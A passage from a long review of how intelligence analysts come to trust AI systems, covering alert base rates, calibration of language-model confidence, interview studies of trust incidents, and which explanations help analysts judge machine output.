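The last group gave the highest trust ratings but relied least on the detector when it raised no alert. The differences in trust and in responses to alerts were small enough to be chance, but the difference in responses when there was no alert was not. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the statistics made no difference.

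The students in the middle group sensibly doubted the detector's alerts, which were right 54% of the time, and accepted its silences, which were right 92% of the time. Their single trust rating of 53 does not reflect this difference. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some students told the researchers that they found steering boring and preferred to look at the photographs, which lowered their measured reliance for reasons unrelated to trust.

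Tielman and colleagues question whether it makes sense to compare a trust rating with a measure of trustworthiness. The two scales have no common unit, so a rating of 53 out of 100 is not 21 points below an accuracy of 74%. Experimenters can show that trust rises when a machine improves, but showing that it has reached the correct level is much harder.

### When ignoring an alert is rational

The National Academies committee hoped that machines would monitor large streams of data and alert analysts to what matters. Most of that data does not matter, so most alerts can be false, as in breast screening. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 reports are important, and that the machine flags 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9 important reports and about 200 unimportant ones. This does not settle whether the alerts are worth checking.

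| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts are right, or 4.3%. The same figure comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged report is important:

P = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

An alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that a report is important from 1 in 1,000 to about 43 in 1,000. If V is the value of finding an important report and C is the value of the time a check takes, acting on an alert is worthwhile on average when 0.043 × V is greater than C, so a find has to be worth more than about 23 checks. At 15 minutes a check, the analyst would spend 52 hours on the whole list, or almost six hours for each important report. That time is well spent if the report reveals a coup, but not if it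 only corrects a minor official's date of birth.

She can often do better by treating some alerts differently from others. Suppose finding an important report is worth 30 checks, so that checking the whole list is worthwhile, and she knows that 50 of the alerts concern army units capable of taking the capital. Those 50 contain 7 of the important reports, and the other 159 contain 2. Finding an important report takes about 7 checks on average in the first group and about 80 in the second, so she should check the 50 and ignore the 159. An observer who saw her dismiss three quarters of the alerts might call this disuse, but it serves her better than checking them all.

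A better machine would help mainly if it raised fewer false alarms. If it caught all 10 important reports but still flagged 2% of the rest, 4.8% of its alerts would be right. If it still caught 9 but flagged only 0.1% of the rest, 47% of its alerts would be right.

Experience with other alarm systems fits this arithmetic. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that operators often respond slowly or not at all when most warnings are false. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is. In such cases the threshold may be at fault rather than the operator. But according to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people also tend to disregard imperfect aids whose advice would help them. To distinguish rational from irrational neglect, a researcher has to know how much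 time and effort a check takes and how much a find is worth, which trust questionnaires don't measure.

The example also shows why an analyst should not aim for a single level of trust in the machine. It classifies 98% of the reports correctly, but a machine that never flagged anything would score 99.9% and be useless. The alerts from the machine in the example are usually wrong. It is almost always right when it does not flag a report, but it still misses one in ten important reports. An analyst needs separate expectations for flagged and unflagged reports, and an idea of what is at stake in each case.

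### Whether "trust" fits language models

An alerting system gives two kinds of output, and its owners can measure the error rate of each. A language model, by contrast, answers almost any kind of question, and its reliability can vary with the subject, the wording and the documents available to it. Lee and See's account can accommodate this in principle, since it holds that trust should be specific to each function. But an autopilot's functions have names and switches, while nothing on the screen shows which questions a language model handles well.

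People tend to fill this gap with habits from dealing with other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar, and whom we would therefore expect to construct sentences well. Researchers found that people generalise about language models in the same way. An analyst who has seen a model summarise a difficult treaty might assume that it can also count the treaty's signatories.

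Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use, and state which version of the model their claims cover. An intelligence agency would then need a separate reliability record for each model and kind of task. Such records would be useful but coarse, because questions of the same kind can differ greatly in difficulty.

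A confidence figure for each answer would be a finer guide, which an analyst could use to decide what to check. The figures would need two properties. *Calibration* means that the figures match how often the machine is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given a figure of 80% are right. *Discrimination* means that right answers receive higher figures than wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that a model can have calibration without discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help an analyst find the errors.

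Recent tests give mixed results on calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. They were graded with a Brier score for the chosen answer alone, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0 the best. A guesser who always said 25% would expect 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest, which scored 0.367. Calibration also varied with the type of question. When asked about facts they had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models were right more often than their stated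 probabilities implied.

Errors in self-assessment were much larger on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chance on each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but its estimates implied about 54. Because the model chose the problems, the list probably over-represents those whose difficulty it underestimated, so the gap might be smaller on problems that somebody else picked.

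The model's estimates were still useful for ranking problems. Their discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, was 71%, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. An analyst deciding which of thirty lines of inquiry to hand to an agent could use such estimates to rank them, but not to forecast how many would succeed.

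With ranking of this quality, a model that withholds its doubtful answers to avoid most errors also loses many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had the same 71% discrimination. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it gave, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With 85% discrimination, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it would still lose about 28%.

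A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to the information it contains about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the output to match the internal signal made stated confidence much better calibrated. Small models that an agency might run on its own computers need particular care. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

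Even a good confidence estimate has to be communicated clearly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models of that period when they read the models' ordinary explanations. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. Numbers may also be harder to interpret than they look. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

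Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer with or without an indication of its confidence or sources. These indications had a small effect on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Setting them aside at that point is reasonable when judging a single answer. The experiment could not show whether people learn over hundreds of answers that one model's "85%" deserves more weight than another's, which is closer to an analyst's situation.

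Yona and colleagues argue that trust in language models can survive error if the models express doubt honestly. People trust doctors who don't know everything, they point out, because those doctors distinguish diagnoses from hypotheses. Similarly, an analyst would trust the model to signal which of its answers are uncertain, and would decide separately whether to rely on each one. This is the most useful sense of "trust" for such systems, but Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model can honestly express confidence in a wrong answer, in which case the analyst gets no warning. When the correct answers later become known, she can test the signal by counting how many of the answers the model gave with 90% confidence were right. For other questions, she has to judge the evidence the model cites.

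## What builds, damages and restores analysts' trust

The most direct evidence on what changes analysts' trust in a machine comes from interviewing them. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) describes 30 incidents in which people working in US intelligence had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The 29 interviewees included collectors as well as analysts, and had worked in many parts of the military and the intelligence agencies.

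### Thirty incidents from intelligence work

Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, in which an interviewer asks about a particular event instead of a general opinion. In a shortened version that Dorton used later, the person thinks of an AI system she really trusts or does not trust, and describes the event that made her feel that way. She says whether it was clear why the system did what it did, and rates her trust from 0 to 10 before the event, after it and at the time of the interview. For the 2022 study, coders independently recorded which factors were present in each story, then settled their differences and calculated how far they had agreed.

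Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors, and most incidents involved at least two factors. Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, an early account of the project, gave counts for nine stories from naval intelligence.

| Factor | Stories of gained trust (4) | Stories of lost trust (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | 0 |
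| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Nine stories are too few to rank the factors. The top two, explainability and usefulness, would have tied if the coders had judged one story differently under each. Explainability also covered any understanding of what a system was doing, how and why, so it included analysts who had learned how the algorithm worked as well as those who had read an explanation on the screen. The result therefore doesn't show that adding explanations to a screen builds trust.

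The stories suggest why understanding mattered. People who knew how a system worked could tell why it had made a mistake and kept using it for what it did well. One collector of signals intelligence found that a system was poor at classifying signals but gave "good enough advice as a tipper", pointing out things a person might have missed. Without this knowledge, people could not set their own limits on a system's use. A ship's captain did not know whether it was safe to override a navigation tool's recommendations, and search-and-rescue planners could not tell whether a mapping product contained errors.

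In these stories, performance meant more than accuracy. One team built forecasting models that worked well when they had enough data, but real operations could never supply enough, and the programme ended. Users of another system believed that its map was correct but did not know what to do about the areas it coloured red. "We realized we don't know what it meant", one said. Red could have meant that they should keep out or that they should be more alert.

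An unexplained software setting can do lasting damage to trust, as one naval story shows. An aircraft carrier was training off the coast of Virginia when a junior sailor on watch reported a dangerous aircraft. The officer in charge of the ship's defences nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that no such aircraft could be there. The sailor did not know that the software classified each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. That setting may be sensible on a warship, where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, but only if users know how to read the result. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section. The section needed nearly half the deployment to regain it, by making correct calls and answering requests for information.

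### Trust in the people around the machine

In that case, a machine's output changed one person's trust in other people. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the reverse in the same 30 incidents and found 27 instances in which other people's dealings with a system changed a user's trust in it. "Supradyadic" means that the trust involves more than the user and the machine.

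| When | What other people did | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Involved users and experts in development, or left them out | 10 |
| Before use | Prepared the system's data well or badly | 7 |
| During use | Checked its output against independent sources | 4 |
| During use | Lacked the knowledge to notice its errors | 2 |
| During use | Provided technical support | 1 |
| After use | Misused its output, or used it in ways the user could not see | 2 |
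| After use | Provided no way to report problems | 1 |

Some users distrusted a system because they knew that inexperienced analysts had labelled its training data and, unable to record a doubt or answer "I don't know", "had to make a call". A user who has no test results for a machine can reasonably judge it by how its makers went about their work. Dorton acknowledges that such cases may be nothing new, since earlier accounts of trust already included poor performance, and poor labelling is a sign of it.

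The two cases about colleagues' knowledge are harder to fit into those accounts. Users trusted a system less because the people around them had come to depend on it and could no longer spot its mistakes. Each error had therefore become more likely to reach a finished report, which is a reason to rely on the system less even if one's estimate of its accuracy is unchanged. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and argue that designers must take care not to interfere with how analysts gain expertise. In Dorton's cases, a loss of expertise had already begun to reduce trust in the tool that caused it.

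Confirmation by other people is valuable only if they reached their conclusion independently. One interviewee trusted the AI more after another intelligence unit confirmed a threat that the AI had identified. If both units had used the same language model on the same reports, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence.

Dorton proposes writing trust as a function of two sets of quantities:

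T = f(v₁, …, vₘ, h₁, …, hₙ)

The v terms are the familiar factors, such as explainability and reliability, and the h terms are other people's interactions with the system. He does not say what form f takes or how to measure the h terms, so the formula cannot yet predict trust, but it is a reminder to include those interactions. He also suggests that some of the cases may be more about whether a system suits the work than whether people trust it.

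An experiment on expert advice suggests that people don't always blame the machine when something goes wrong. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants received advice from a human adviser, who in some conditions had support from an AI assistant. When the adviser made errors, participants rated the adviser as less trustworthy, expert, honest and well-meaning, but their ratings of the AI assistant did not change significantly. This is reasonable, because the errors were the adviser's. But a policymaker who finds a mistake in an intelligence report often can't know whether it came from the analyst or her software. If the policymaker blames the person who presented it, as the officer on the carrier did, the analyst has more to lose from trusting the machine than its owners do.

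### Organisations and decision-makers

*The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of US analysts, focuses on collaboration, the transparency of algorithms, accountability and management in the workplace. Each can affect whether an analyst uses a system, whatever she thinks of its answers. For example, she may believe its summaries but avoid it if managers can read her searches, or if nobody has decided who is responsible for its mistakes. A later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* (Vogel, 2026), argues that agencies need to consider such human factors before they design a system.

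*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examines what analysts need in order to trust machine learning. It draws on consultations with people involved in UK national security. According to the trade publication UKAuthority, the study found that how analysts handle a system's output depends heavily on their working context. It recommends building the software into tools and workflows that analysts already use, and having them test prototypes and screens. Because existing explanations tend to be mathematical, it also calls for a standard vocabulary and for different explanations for analysts, data scientists and oversight bodies. An analyst deciding whether to cite an output needs different information from an inspector checking whether the agency acted lawfully.

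*Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) supports the emphasis on fit. Analysts evaluated an AI system for their work, and the drawbacks they found lay mainly in its poor match with their organisations' formats, not in the underlying technology. An analyst who has to retype a machine's output before her editor will accept it may decide the machine is not worth using.

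*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), another Turing Institute study, looked at the people who receive analysts' reports. It used interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election using invented output from a plausible AI classifier. The officials were more confident that AI could identify events than that it could work out their causes. They were also more willing to trust its findings when non-AI sources supported them.

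Both preferences are cautious, but the second limits what the machine can add, because an official who followed it would set aside the machine's most valuable findings, those that no other source contains. Hughes and colleagues point out that looking for other sources by hand can also use up the time the machine saved. A reasonable compromise would be to treat an uncorroborated finding as a reason to collect more information before acting on it. The officials knew that researchers were watching them and that their choices had no real consequences, so they may have been more careful than they would be in a crisis.

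Hughes and colleagues recommend training decision-makers in order to "build their trust" in assessments that use AI. Trust is a doubtful goal for training, because an official who learns to trust every such assessment more is no better at recognising a weak one. They also recommend short briefings before important decisions on the particular system's limits and how much confidence its output deserves, which are better suited to building calibrated trust.

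### MITRE's list of trust questions

Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, turned such stories into questions for developers. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and objected that software teams can't tell what to do from principles such as fairness and transparency. They drew on 67 incidents: 29 from earlier studies, 30 from a public database of AI failures, and eight from new interviews with people in national security, aviation and healthcare. For each incident they asked what had affected trust, what had contributed to it, whether developers could have done anything about it, and what question would have prompted them to do so. They merged the resulting 101 items into 53.

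Several of Dorton and Stanley's questions for developers concern the evidence behind an output. One interviewee lost trust in a search system that mixed original reports with commentary on them. That distinction matters greatly in intelligence, so Dorton and Stanley ask how users value different kinds of source. The designers of another system removed the raw signals from the display when they introduced AI. They put the signals back after users protested, because users relied on small cues in them to see what the AI had missed. Dorton and Stanley therefore also ask which raw data users might need and how to make it available without cluttering the screen.

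The list is more useful for finding possible problems than for ranking them. Dorton and Stanley agreed on their categories through discussion, without the independent coding used in the 2022 study, and make no claim about how common each problem is. Nearly all the cases from the public database involve lost trust, and some have little to do with intelligence analysis, such as one in which a security robot collided with a toddler. Dorton and Stanley also recognise that developers could dismiss awkward questions as irrelevant or answer them superficially. An intelligence agency may get the most from the list by having analysts and developers answer the questions separately and then comparing their answers.

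### First impressions, errors and recovery

Trust often begins before a person has used the machine. In one of the naval stories, a newcomer trusted a tool a little from the start because the team was already using it. Habits from older systems also affect trust. One of Dorton and Stanley's interviewees abandoned a new search system because it did not treat "AND" and "OR" as every earlier system had. Hughes and colleagues warn that a well-publicised failure of one AI system could lead decision-makers to disregard the output of a different one.

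A simple model shows how far trust ought to move as experience accumulates. Suppose the analyst watching for a coup starts with no idea how accurate a machine is, and treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. If its accuracy is constant and its answers are independent of one another, then after s right answers out of n, her estimate of the chance that the next answer is right should be:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

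This is Laplace's rule of succession. After eight right answers and no errors, her estimate is 9/10, or 90%.

| What happens next | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| The ninth answer is right | 91% |
| The ninth answer is wrong | 82% |
| The ninth is wrong and the next nine are right | 90% |

One error lowers her estimate by eight percentage points, while one more success would have raised it by less than one. She then needs nine successes in a row to return to her earlier estimate. Trust should change this way when a machine makes its first error after a short, error-free record, though an observer might think she had overreacted.

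An analyst loses less trust in a machine after an error if the machine has a good reputation. If colleagues have told her about 80 earlier right answers and she counts them as her own, her estimate of its reliability falls from 98.9% to 97.8% after the error. Counting them is justified if the colleagues used the machine for similar questions. If their 80 answers were summaries of newspapers and hers were about intercepted calls, counting theirs hides a sign that the machine may be less reliable on calls.

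The model also shows how trust can fail to recover. An analyst who stops using the machine after its error receives no new evidence, so her estimate stays at 82% however much the machine improves. Something like this happened to one of Dorton and Harper's interviewees. After an incident had lowered this person's trust, the system was so awkward to use that finding anything relevant took hours a day. The person used it less often and never regained the trust. An awkward interface can therefore make a temporary loss of trust permanent, even if the machine becomes no less accurate.

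People can come to trust a machine more even when it makes mistakes. One interviewee had gained confidence because "the algorithm consistently gives results that are imperfect". Users can learn to expect and correct an error that recurs in the same conditions, and its absence can even be a sign that something has broken. Laplace's rule does not account for this, because it counts errors without regard to their pattern.

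### Apologies, explanations and corrections

An apology, an explanation and a correction each give the analyst different information. Suppose the machine got one of nine answers wrong because it misread a handwritten order. It could apologise, explain that it often misreads handwriting, or be put back into use with better handwriting recognition.

An apology from a program is weaker evidence about future behaviour than one from a colleague, because a designer can make the program apologise after every complaint. A colleague's apology suggests that she knows what went wrong and cares enough to avoid repeating it. The program's apology may make the analyst more willing to keep using it, but it should not change her estimate of 82%. If it restores her trust without changing the error rate, her trust becomes less well calibrated.

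An explanation can change the estimate if it helps her predict the next error. If six of the nine documents were typed and three were handwritten, the machine was right on all six typed documents and on two of the three handwritten ones. By Laplace's rule, her estimates become 88% for typed documents and 60% for handwritten ones. The explanation has restored most of her trust in the machine for typed documents and reduced it for handwritten ones. The explanation may also be wrong, since the machine could have failed for a reason unrelated to handwriting. She can test it by checking whether later errors also involve handwriting.

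Of the three, only a correction makes the machine more accurate, but it also weakens her evidence, because the nine answers came from the old version and the new one may have lost an ability. Dorton and Stanley therefore ask how users will learn of updates and understand their effects. After a correction, she should repeat some of her earlier checks, including checks on typed documents that had caused no trouble.

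The incidents do not allow a fair comparison of these repairs, because nobody assigned similar people to different repairs after the same error. In one incident, a team that had lost trust in a system changed its own work instead, going through every line of data before giving it to the machine. This made the output safer and kept the system in use, but it took a great deal of labour. A manager looking only at usage figures might have concluded that the team's trust had recovered.

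Giving analysts a way to report faults may also help. One of Dorton's interviewees lost trust because there was no way to tell the developers what was wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that giving a system feedback changed how accurate users thought it was and how much they trusted it, and that the effects differed between more and less subjective tasks. Feedback from the system to the user can also raise trust. Miller, in *New Research Explores How AI Can Build Trust in Knowledge Work*, reports a study by Carnegie Mellon researchers in which AI systems that gave workers real-time feedback improved both their performance and their trust. Neither study concerned intelligence analysts. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review the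 wider research and conclude that trust in AI varies between systems, people and contexts. This is a reason to repeat such experiments with analysts before relying on the results.

### Fluent writing and invented sources

Most of the systems in Dorton and Harper's stories produced classifications, maps or search results. A language model produces prose, which readers are used to judging by how well it reads. This works to some extent with human authors. Suppose that half of the drafts an analyst receives from junior colleagues are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written draft then has a 67% chance of being sound. If half of a language model's drafts are also sound, but 98% of both the sound and the unsound ones are well written, a well-written draft has only a 50% chance of being sound. An analyst who judges the model's well-written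 drafts as she would a colleague's will overestimate their chance of being sound by 17 percentage points.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated language models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. This is consistent with such a habit, though they did not test analysts. Analysts would find the habit hard to correct through experience, because the right answer may not emerge for years. They would remember a fluent assessment as a success if it was never shown to be wrong.

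References should be a better basis for trust than style, because analysts can check them. Hughes and colleagues consider accurate citations essential for verifying a language model's output. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts. Its designers planned to include references in each report, give users tools to check the conclusions, and let trust build gradually as the system proved reliable.

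But language models can invent sources that look real, and a quick check can miss them. Suppose a draft has 20 references and two are invented. An analyst who checks five at random has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong:

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) ≈ 0.55

An analyst who checks a few of a draft's 20 references and finds no errors may trust the draft more than if she had checked nothing, even if two of the others are invented. Software could compare all 20 with the agency's files and find the ones that do not exist. It would have more difficulty telling whether a real report supports the sentence that cites it, so a person would still have to read the report, and the analyst may not have clearance to open it.

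Finding an invented source should damage an analyst's trust more than finding a wrong figure. A wrong figure is a reason to check the other figures, but an invented source shows that the model can produce a convincing reference to something that doesn't exist. The analyst then has little reason to rely on the remaining references until somebody has opened them. The discovery need not lower her trust in the same model to translate a document she has in front of her.

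Work on cybersecurity analysts, who investigate attacks on computer networks, also warns against interfaces that make AI look infallible. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of explanation designs for AI assistants, recommends showing uncertainty and aiming for appropriate trust. According to the study, experienced analysts benefit from detailed explanations they can manipulate, while novices and people under time pressure may need summaries. But the people who need summaries also have the least opportunity to notice that fluent text is wrong.

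### What people say moved them

Interviews record what people remember and how they explain it. Analysts asked for a defining event will describe the carrier's false alarm, but probably not six months in which they gradually stopped opening the documents a machine cited. The stories also leave out events that didn't change trust. Explainability appeared in all five naval stories of lost trust, but if people in naval intelligence deal with unexplained outputs every day, most of those outputs may not reduce their trust. Estimating the effect would require knowing what share of unexplained outputs were followed by a loss of trust.

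People may also give reasons that sound right to them. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), researchers asked subject-matter experts, including at least one from the US Navy, what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Several wanted to understand its logic, and others mentioned its past performance or how it conveyed uncertainty. One replied that "Trust cannot be digitized". These answers to a general question closely resemble the reasons Dorton and Harper's interviewees gave for real changes in trust. Both groups may be right about themselves, or people may share a theory of what ought to make a machine trustworthy and use it to interpret their memories.

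Experiments at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, give grounds for caution about people's own accounts of how much they rely on AI. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), experienced professionals made judgements with the help of AI recommendations. Those who received more explainable recommendations reported relying on them more, but their decisions showed no greater reliance. In another of Hood's experiments, people who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed each time, and their survey answers suggested that they did so knowingly. Self-reports were therefore misleading in the first experiment and informative in the second, and an interviewer could not have told the difference.

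Interviews are still useful, partly because controlled studies of analysts are difficult. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's laboratory, reports that structured experiments helped less than its staff had hoped. Few military analysts were free to take part, sometimes too few for statistically significant results, and nobody could know what would have happened if the analysts had decided differently. Talking to analysts and watching them work revealed things that a score would miss, such as the feeling that using some AI systems was like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that researchers study trust too narrowly and should observe it more in real settings.

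Agencies could combine the two kinds of evidence by comparing interviews with the records their systems already keep. If an analyst says that an invented source destroyed her trust, the agency can check the logs to see whether she opened more of the cited documents in the following weeks, and for how long. The logs would not record what she felt. She would also need to know in advance who could read them, because an analyst who suspects that her manager is checking may open documents she doesn't intend to read.

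## What a machine's explanation should contain, and what it achieves

When analysts describe gaining or losing trust in a machine, they often mention whether they understood it. Understanding a machine can mean knowing what evidence supports an output, how the machine produced the output, how uncertain the output is, or what the machine generally does well and badly. A machine can explain any one of these without the others, and each helps an analyst with a different decision.

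### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose an analyst is investigating purchases for a foreign missile programme. She tells an AI system that she suspects two trading companies of working together, and asks it to search the customs records. The system reports that machine tools that one company imported in March went to the same buyer as carbon fibre that the other imported in May.

| Kind of explanation | What the system could tell her | What she could do with it |
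|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Both customs forms give the same telephone number | Open the forms and judge whether a shared number shows a common buyer |
| Process | It compared telephone numbers across 40,000 records, and her stated suspicion also influenced its answer | Repeat the search without mentioning the suspicion |
| Doubt | It puts the chance of a common buyer at 70%, because the number may belong to a shared office | Find out who else uses the number |
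| Strengths and weaknesses | It reads forms accurately but often links unrelated firms that share contact details | Decide how far to rely on this claim and later ones |

An analyst learns most by combining the evidence for a claim with the system's past accuracy on that kind of evidence. Suppose 80% of the links the system proposed in the past were right, but only 58% of those based on a telephone number alone. If the system gives a 70% probability to a new link based only on a telephone number, the analyst should start from 58%, and the system's estimate looks too high.

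The workshop participants wanted explanations to keep a person's mental model of the machine accurate. An account of strengths and weaknesses does this most directly, since it describes where the machine fails. Laird and colleagues also asked how to train people to know machines' capabilities, "especially their unusual behaviors and failure modes". Evidence contributes less, because the analyst could confirm the telephone number on both forms and still not know what the system will get wrong next. A description of the process can help her predict errors that nobody has yet counted, if the description is true. A statement of doubt improves her mental model only if the system tends to be wrong where it expresses doubt.

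### The agent-transparency model

Machines that carry out tasks over time also need to explain what they are in the middle of doing. Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model for this purpose in 2014, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extended it to teamwork. The model draws on a theory by Endsley in which people perceive what is around them, comprehend it and project what will happen next. It has three levels of information for an agent to display:

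1. what it is doing, including its current state, goals and plans;
2. why it is doing it, including its reasoning and the constraints it has considered;
3. what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty of its predictions.

An agent still working on the shipments might report that it is searching port records for other firms with the same telephone number because it has no bank records. It might add that it expects to finish in two hours, with a 60% chance of identifying the buyer. If the analyst knows that a colleague obtained the bank records this morning, she can redirect the search. Without the agent's reasons, she might not realise that it needed those records. *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion* (Braines, 2024), a thesis on tools for open-source intelligence, therefore pairs "explainable" AI with "tellable" AI, which can take in knowledge from its user.

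Researchers tested the model with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot through a display, and each used four versions of the display. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed all three levels of information than when it showed only the first two, and their workload did not rise. Adding details of the robot's uncertainty about its information brought no further benefit.

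Participants also trusted the robot most when they saw all three levels, though higher trust is an improvement only if the robot was trustworthy. Other experiments that the 2018 paper reviews had differing results for time and workload. In one, operators who saw information about a classifier's accuracy and uncertainty identified more targets correctly but took longer and had a higher workload. In another, on a planning agent, performance improved without increases in time or workload.

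The model is better suited to explaining a search in progress than a finished claim. Once the agent has reported that two shipments are linked, the analyst needs to see the customs forms more than the agent's plans. The model also has no level that covers the agent's long-run record.

### What US analytic standards require

American analysts already have rules for explaining their own conclusions. After the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, a 2004 act of Congress led to formal analytic standards, now in the directive ICD 203. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) worked out what a generative AI tool would have to provide for analysts to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and the other to analyse alternatives.

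| Subject | What McMahon would require of the tool | Application to the shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Citations that let the analyst open the originals, and a clear sign of which words come directly from them | The two customs forms, with the telephone number quoted |
| Assumptions | The premises of the argument, consistent throughout and revised when new information arrives | Companies that give the same number have the same buyer |
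| Alternatives | Another plausible account, with its own assumptions and the reasons it is less persuasive | A freight agent put its own number on both forms |

McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, also wants tools to separate facts from interpretations. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. Saying that the suspect drove "evasively" would already be an interpretation. The tool should give the facts first, then cite a source for the idea that such driving may be an attempt to detect surveillance. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its finding.

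These requirements mostly concern whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a tool could meet them without revealing how it reached its answer. That is often enough, because the analyst can check whether the forms show the same number. But the process matters when she counts the machine's agreement as support for her view. If the system proposed the link because she had said she suspected one, its agreement is not an independent judgement, though the telephone number still adds to her case.

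Another of the nine standards partly covers this, since it requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their methods as well as their sources. McMahon also cites principles from NIST, the US standards institute, including that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. He recommends amending ICD 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must rely on independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would keep responsibility with analysts, but they may find it hard to separate their own judgement from an AI draft they have already read.

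### Passing uncertainty on to decision-makers

A minister who reads the analyst's report has little time for technical detail, so Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying it in stages. The analyst would receive several measures of the AI system, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. She would reduce them to two, the system's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence the standard terms for probability and confidence that British analysts already use.

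The exercise with senior officials showed that one level of detail does not suit everyone. Some wanted to know how developers had trained and tested the system. Another official said of AI, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a report that any reader can understand, with technical information available on request, perhaps in an annex. They don't think every use of AI needs a label, since details about a tool could lead officials to give its findings too much weight and set other sources aside.

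A single rating can hide what matters for a particular claim. As the earlier example of alerts showed, a system can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of what it flags. A minister deciding whether to seize a cargo needs to know how often the system's reported links are real, so the analyst should base the rating on that.

### Explanations and acceptance

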